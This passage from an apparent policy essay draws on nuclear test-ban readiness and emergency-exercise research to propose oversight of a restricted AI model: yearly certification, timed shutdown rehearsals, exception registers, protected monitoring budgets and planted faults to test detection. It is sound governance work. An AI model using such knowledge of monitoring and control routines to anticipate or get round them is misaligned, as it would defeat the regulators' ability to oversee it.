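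The less comfortable reading is that readiness kept testing available for other purposes. In 2020 officials debated a test as a way to gain leverage in arms talks with Russia and China, a purpose unrelated to whether American warheads worked. The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes the current readiness policy as covering tests to assess the stockpile "or if otherwise directed by the President". The government could therefore use the crews and tunnels it maintains for a technical emergency to carry out a test for political reasons. To prevent this, the Federation of American Scientists proposes requiring officials to certify a technical need before any explosive test.

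Both readings have some merit. The yearly assessment addressed people's doubts in 1995 about whether the warheads were reliable. By 2025 the argument was about parity with other countries, which the assessment doesn't cover. Testing came back into discussion even though nobody had certified that Clinton's condition was met. Self-interest may also explain the long restraint better than any routine does. The United States learned more from its past tests than most countries did from theirs, and experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) think a return to testing would let others catch up.

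The held model's evaluators could adopt the yearly certification by signing a statement on whether the parties would impose this restriction today. The statement should cover both rivals' actions and the model's capabilities, because the next argument for loosening the restriction may come from either. If the owner keeps staff and computers ready for a wider release, the terms should also name the finding that would permit it and should not let the owner proceed without that finding.

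### Whether exercises improve a real response

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one. Most of the evidence that such exercises help comes from participants' own reports. Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed research on health emergency exercises in 2017 and found that participants usually felt more knowledgeable and confident, but few studies had checked how they performed in a real emergency. In a later study of health staff who responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, those who had taken part in exercises said they had felt better prepared, though this could be because keener staff are more likely to attend.

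The same attack shows that rehearsal is not enough if the problems it reveals go unfixed. A year earlier, Manchester's emergency services had staged a full-scale mock terrorist attack. The police officer coordinating the response was overloaded, and the other services struggled to get information. The police did not fix the problem. On the night of the bombing it happened again, and firefighters took more than two hours to reach the arena. Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, also exposed serious gaps in Britain's plans, but by June 2020 the government had fully dealt with fewer than half of the exercise's 22 recommendations.

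Exercises are clearly a good way to find faults, but there is much less evidence that they improve a response if nobody repairs those faults. Every fault found in a rehearsal of the held model's shutdown should have a named owner and a deadline, and the next rehearsal should start by retesting the old faults. Simply having a plan may help too. In the tornado survey by Trainor and colleagues, people without a household emergency plan had less than half the odds of taking protective action that people with one had, though cautious people are also more likely to make plans.

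### A maintenance schedule

The owner and the regulator could agree on these tasks while the danger is still fresh in everyone's mind. Nobody has tested which intervals work best, so these are a starting point.

| Task | How often | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Count exceptions and compare each with the original terms | Every quarter | A request cites an earlier exception as its justification |
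| Rehearse the cut from 100 users to ten, and time it | Twice a year, once without notice | The same fault appears in two rehearsals |
| Set the monitoring budget | Every year, for three years ahead | Someone proposes a cut because nothing has happened |
| Brief new officials on the threat assessment | Within 30 days of their appointment | Nobody in office can explain why the restriction exists |
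| Publish what the evaluators checked | Every quarter, even if they found nothing | A report is late, or the owner refuses access |
| Re-estimate the response window and certify the restriction | Every year | The evaluators copy last year's answer without new tests |

For each exception, the register should record the original limit, how far the exception departs from it, who approved the exception and when it ends. If the parties renew an exception twice, it should go to a full review, where they either openly change the limit or return to it.

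Small budget cuts can be hard to notice because no single one looks like an attack on the arrangement, but a monitoring budget that shrinks by 7 percent a year loses about half its value in ten years. A fixed fee from every user, paid directly to the evaluators, would make the money harder to divert. The parties should also set a minimum number of tests, since a protected budget buys less as wages rise.

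New officials have to learn the arrangement, but they are also useful critics of it. Vaughan writes that a newcomer may see that something is wrong but accept it once told that this is how things are done. The regulator could therefore give new staff the original terms and the register, and ask for their written objections before colleagues explain the exceptions.

When the evaluators publish what they checked, they should also say what their methods could have missed, as the test-ban monitors did with their 500-tonne figure. A finding of no misuse means little if the owner's logs cover only half of the users' sessions.

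Routine checks can become a formality. Once a year, the evaluators could plant a harmless fault, such as a user account that nobody approved, and measure how long the owner takes to find it. If the account is still open after three months, the parties should repair the monitoring before they admit anyone else.
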